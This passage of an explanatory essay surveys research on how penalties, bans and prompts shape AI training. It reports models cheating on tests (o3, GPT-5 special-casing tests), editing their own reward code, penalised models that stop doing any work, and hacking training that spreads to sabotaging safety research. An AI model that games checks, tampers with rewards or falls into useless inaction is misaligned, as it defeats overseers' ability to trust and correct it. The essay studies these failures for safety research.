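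Another commenter replied that this works only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "reward comes from button presses" may be simpler than any accurate description of what those people want. A preference for simple rules would then lead the network to the wrong one.

The result also depends on what the robot does in training. Suppose walking round the furniture earns 6 points, a short cut that breaks a white vase earns 10 minus a penalty of 100, and a short cut that breaks a blue vase earns 9. If the robot only breaks white vases, the broad and narrow rules fit its experience equally well, and it may learn the broad one. But if it sometimes breaks a blue vase, it earns 3 points more than it would by walking round, and training strengthens that behaviour. With enough of these rewards, it will learn that blue vases are an exception,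 however simple the broad rule is. So a network may extend a ban to similar actions that it never tries in training, because training can't reward them, but still learn that the ones it does try are allowed.

### A penalty for destructive commands

In *RLVP*, Bojie Li and Noah Shi tested a penalty of this kind on a language model with 4 billion parameters. They used TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which a model types commands into a working computer system. A program deducted points whenever the model issued a destructive command, such as one that erased a directory or database. They compared this with training that rewarded only task success, and ran each version five times.

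| Average result | Reward for success only | Reward for success plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | About 4 | About 13 |

The penalty reduced violations by 82% without making the model do less. The rate fell from almost one violation for every productive action to about one for every 20. The difference in tasks completed is small enough to be chance.

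This shows that a penalty can greatly reduce the behaviour it covers. It is weaker evidence of what replaces that behaviour, because Li and Shi did not count harmful commands outside the penalised set. A model that stopped erasing a directory but overwrote all its files with blanks could do the same damage without a violation. The low success rate also limits the comparison with the vase story, where the robot looks for another short cut because short cuts are rewarded. This model rarely completed a task by any route.

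Li and Shi acknowledge that success rates were close to the minimum possible and that they had to identify the penalties by hand. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an assistant for phone calls and customer service and so has a commercial interest in methods like this one. According to the acknowledgements, a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper, while the two researchers directed and reviewed its work.

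In another of their tests, the penalty led to inaction. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems, with a penalty for each failed step and no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three runs, because it could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing. When they added credit for progress, two of the three runs still collapsed. In a simulation of airline customer service, the model soon stopped taking risky actions, which kept it from breaking a rule about confirming them.

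Doing nothing was the best-scoring option that these penalties left open. It bears little resemblance to the penalised behaviour, and it is harmless in a cleaning robot but not in a system that answers emergency calls.

Instead of relying on narrow rules, a designer could let a model judge whether an action breaks the spirit of a ban. Li and Shi tested a limited version of this, in which a small model judged its own actions against rules that a program could also check. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. After training with the program's penalties, it averaged 0.38 violations per attempt, but after training with its own judgements, it averaged 0.94 and none of its attempts succeeded. Li and Shi attribute the worse result to the false flags, so even a judge that catches every violation may be a poor source of penalties.

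### Penalising any lasting change

Designers can also stop listing bad acts and penalise side effects in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a method of this kind at DeepMind. At each step, the agent receives

r − β · d,

where r is the reward for its task, d measures how far the world has moved from a chosen baseline, and β sets the price of moving it.

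Their measure of d is the average loss of reachable states:

d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0).

Here S is the set of all possible states of the world, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

Suppose the world consists of two vases, each whole or broken, so it has four possible states. All four are reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking either vase makes two of them permanently unreachable, so d is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both leaves only one state, so d is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can restore the baseline, is 1 in both cases, so it would give an agent that had broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

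With β at 10, the robot loses 5 points for breaking one vase, whatever its colour. The white-vase short cut now scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the blue-vase one scores 9 − 5 = 4, so the robot walks round the furniture for 6. If the robot's task is to make an omelette worth 20 points, it can still break the eggs.

Krakovna and her colleagues use two conveyor belts to illustrate how the choice of baseline creates new problems. On one, a dish of sushi is moving towards a hungry customer. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, eating the sushi counts as irreversible damage, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away. On the other, a vase will fall and break unless the agent rescues it, which earns a reward. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

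In both cases, the penalty itself creates the bad incentive, much as one of the bans in the heroin story gave the AI a reason to close a psychiatric ward.

Krakovna and colleagues solved both problems by comparing the projected later effects of each action with those of doing nothing at that moment. An agent that puts a vase on the belt loses points at once, because the vase will break if the agent does nothing more. The same method would penalise Asimov's robot for letting go of the weight, before the robot could decide not to catch it.

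They didn't claim a complete solution, and their agents learned tables of values in very small grid worlds, so the experiments don't show how a neural network would generalise from a penalty. Alex Turner and colleagues built on the first version of the paper by measuring changes in an agent's ability to pursue many different goals. The revised paper also tests that measure, which worked about as well as counting reachable states. A program can calculate exactly what remains reachable in a small grid, but not on a computer full of files, which may be one reason why *RLVP* returned to a list of forbidden actions.

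### Telling a model not to cheat

A developer can also state a ban in words. An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so it can restrain the model only if earlier training has taught the model to obey. But researchers can easily test its effect by comparing results with and without it.

In one early test, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR gave OpenAI's model o3 a programming task on which it often cheated, and added various instructions. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had a "nearly negligible" effect, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists and having real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

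With 20 runs for each instruction, a fall from 80% to 60% could easily be due to chance, so a moderate effect might have gone unnoticed. The task was also unusually tempting. Across another large collection of tasks, an earlier version of o3 cheated in only 0.7% of runs, although METR may have missed some cases.

A model that cheats after being told "do not cheat" is breaking the ban outright rather than finding a gap in it. The AI in the heroin story did the same when the penalty was too small to deter it. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the cheating. When o3 was asked ten times whether one of its cheating plans fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time, so in that case it cheated despite being able to recognise that the user didn't want it to.

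More detailed instructions can work much better. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that no correct program could pass the tests. For example, a test might require a program that identifies prime numbers to report that 7 is not prime. A model can pass only by violating the specification, so every pass is cheating.

All the prompts told the model not to modify the tests. With the looser prompts, which added little else, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of one set of short tasks. The strictest prompt also told the model not to tailor its code to pass a faulty test, but to stop and explain the fault. GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Stricter wording made less difference in larger software projects. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% with a looser prompt to 54% with a strict one, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55% to 50%.

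Some models obeyed the ban on modifying the tests and still cheated. GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, which allowed two contradictory tests to pass. Some other programs counted how often a test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. Others recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. These tricks are close substitutes for editing a test because each produces a pass without a correct program.

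They look like nearest unblocked strategies, but every prompt contained the ban, so the comparison can't show that the ban caused them. Making the tests read-only is a better experiment, because it removes an option the models had been using. Zhong and colleagues found this particularly effective against cheating by Opus 4.1, which had mainly edited tests. The other tricks remained available, so a maximiser with the goal of passing would have switched to them. Opus 4.1 apparently switched much less often than the thought experiments would predict, though other models kept using those tricks.

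Letting the models flag a faulty task for a person and stop was even more effective for some of them. GPT-5's cheating rate on the larger projects fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but the rate for Opus 4.1 changed much less. Giving models this acceptable option is like raising the score for careful cleaning from 6 to 9.5 in the vase example.

Tests outside programming found similar results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight situations, five of which involved no coding. In one, a sales agent that couldn't honestly meet its quota could record an invalid sale. Every model exploited its instructions at least sometimes in most of the situations. Forbidding a particular exploit, or allowing the model to give up, substantially reduced the rate of exploitation but didn't bring it to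 zero.

### Closing loopholes and counting the next ones

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report the closest real counterpart to Yudkowsky's rounds of patching in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to score well under simulated rules, such as those for airline tickets, drug patents and credit cards. The model read the rules, the scoring system and every patch so far, then wrote plans. Another language model simulated each plan's results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a patch to close it, and later plans that violated the patch received no reward.

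For 32 of these simulations, Liu and colleagues took real regulations and removed amendments that authorities had introduced to close loopholes. After ten rounds of training, the model had found loopholes matching 61% of the missing amendments. The figure was 43% when the same model saw a growing list of patches but its weights didn't change.

Under the drug patent rules, for example, the model's first loophole used repeated lawsuits to delay cheaper generic drugs by 30 months at a time, a tactic Congress had restricted in 2003. It then found deals in which the patent holder pays a rival to stay off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. Later loopholes included moving patients to a slightly different product before generic competition arrives. All of these keep competitors away for longer, so each is a natural substitute for the last.

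The researchers extended training to 100 rounds for five sets of rules:

| Rules | Distinct loopholes found | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The total of 219 loopholes supports the claim that one patch is seldom enough. The other columns are more encouraging for people who write patches. Three of the five runs reached their best score by round 12, so most of the later loopholes were worth less. In four runs, none of the model's last-round plans passed, apparently because every plan broke one of the accumulated patches or was otherwise invalid. These runs look more like a model running out of loopholes than the persistent contest between loopholes and patches that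 Liu and colleagues describe. However, they add that later plans often kept an old exploit and merely described it in more compliant language.

The setting was also unusually favourable to finding loopholes. A valid plan earned a bonus if it beat the previous best score, which encouraged the model to keep searching. Its earlier training data probably covered many of the historical loopholes, since sampling many plans from the model before this training found 54% of them. In invented worlds, where knowledge of history was less useful, sampling found 61% of the planted loopholes, compared with 52% for training. Language models judged whether plans matched the loopholes, although they agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases.

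When the penalties in the scoring system were multiplied by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones, as Yudkowsky's scheme would predict.

Penalising the model for moving away from the base policy made little difference either. On three sets of rules, the model found 70% of the loopholes without the penalty and between 67% and 73% with it. The penalty was probably too weak. Rewards ranged from 0 to 2 and the highest penalty coefficient was 0.5, so under the formula for KL-regularised training, a plan with the top reward could still become e⁴, or about 55, times as likely relative to a plan with no reward. That is more than enough to reinforce loopholes the untrained model already suggests fairly often.

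*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's language models, describes training tasks in which a model repairs software. Files left over from setting up a project could reveal the solution, so the developers cleaned them up and then used a "hack agent" to look for remaining weaknesses. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up had missed. They closed these and ran the agent again, repeating this until it found no successful exploit in any of the task environments.

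The developers changed the tasks instead of penalising the model, so a closed exploit was no longer possible. Their success also fits the earlier point that patching can be completed when the set of options is fixed and reasonably small. But they know only that this agent found no more exploits, and a more capable one might find others.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

The experiments so far mostly concern what else a model does to earn its reward. Training can also change behaviour unrelated to the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests tool-using AI agents, cites recent work suggesting that models which learn to exploit loopholes may also become more deceptive in other situations.

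In the best-known example, from early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. They asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should rule over humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

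The control experiment used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The hostile answers almost disappeared, so what the model learned evidently depended on what the code implied about the assistant as well as on the code itself. Penalising a network for breaking a white vase might likewise teach it different lessons, depending on whether it connects the penalty with colour, carelessness or the owner's feelings.

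In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to cooperate with malicious users and to sabotage research on AI safety. Standard safety training, based mainly on conversations, made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the bad behaviour remained in tasks where it acted as an agent.

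They had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on the programming tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, apparently because cheating with permission taught it much less about how to behave elsewhere. Explaining the reason for a penalty might, by the same mechanism, help a good lesson carry over to more situations, but that needs its own test.

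Ordinary training can also spread cheating, although more weakly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement training for reasoning on many maths and coding problems. The later model in each pair exploited its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding situations and 43% in the others. Greater ability explains part of this, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in a task to cheat.

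Models can also generalise good behaviour from a brief instruction. For one experiment in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic researchers trained models using feedback from another AI that followed a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned to give harmless answers and stopped expressing a desire for power, although the principle didn't mention power. This is much like what Armstrong hoped for, a system that could work out unlisted prohibitions for itself. However, more detailed principles gave better control over particular harms. The experiment also measured what the models said in conversation, not what they would do to achieve a goal.

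A model trained to refuse one behaviour can also learn to refuse based on the wrong feature of a request. Models often refused when Liu and colleagues asked directly for loopholes in a set of rules, but almost never when asked for plans that would score well under the same rules, even though many of those plans used loopholes. The models also refused direct requests far more often when the rules described realistic institutions than when they described invented worlds with matching loopholes. Refusal seems to have spread to requests that sounded alike, but not to others that had the same effect.

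A 2024 study by Carson Denison and colleagues, also at Anthropic, is closer to the vase experiment. They trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn rewards improperly, beginning with flattery of users' political views. In well under 1% of trials, the model went on to edit the code that calculated its reward, which it hadn't been trained to do. The researchers then retrained it not to exploit the early tasks. This made the model tamper with its reward less often, even though the retraining never directly penalised tampering, but it didn't stop the tampering entirely.
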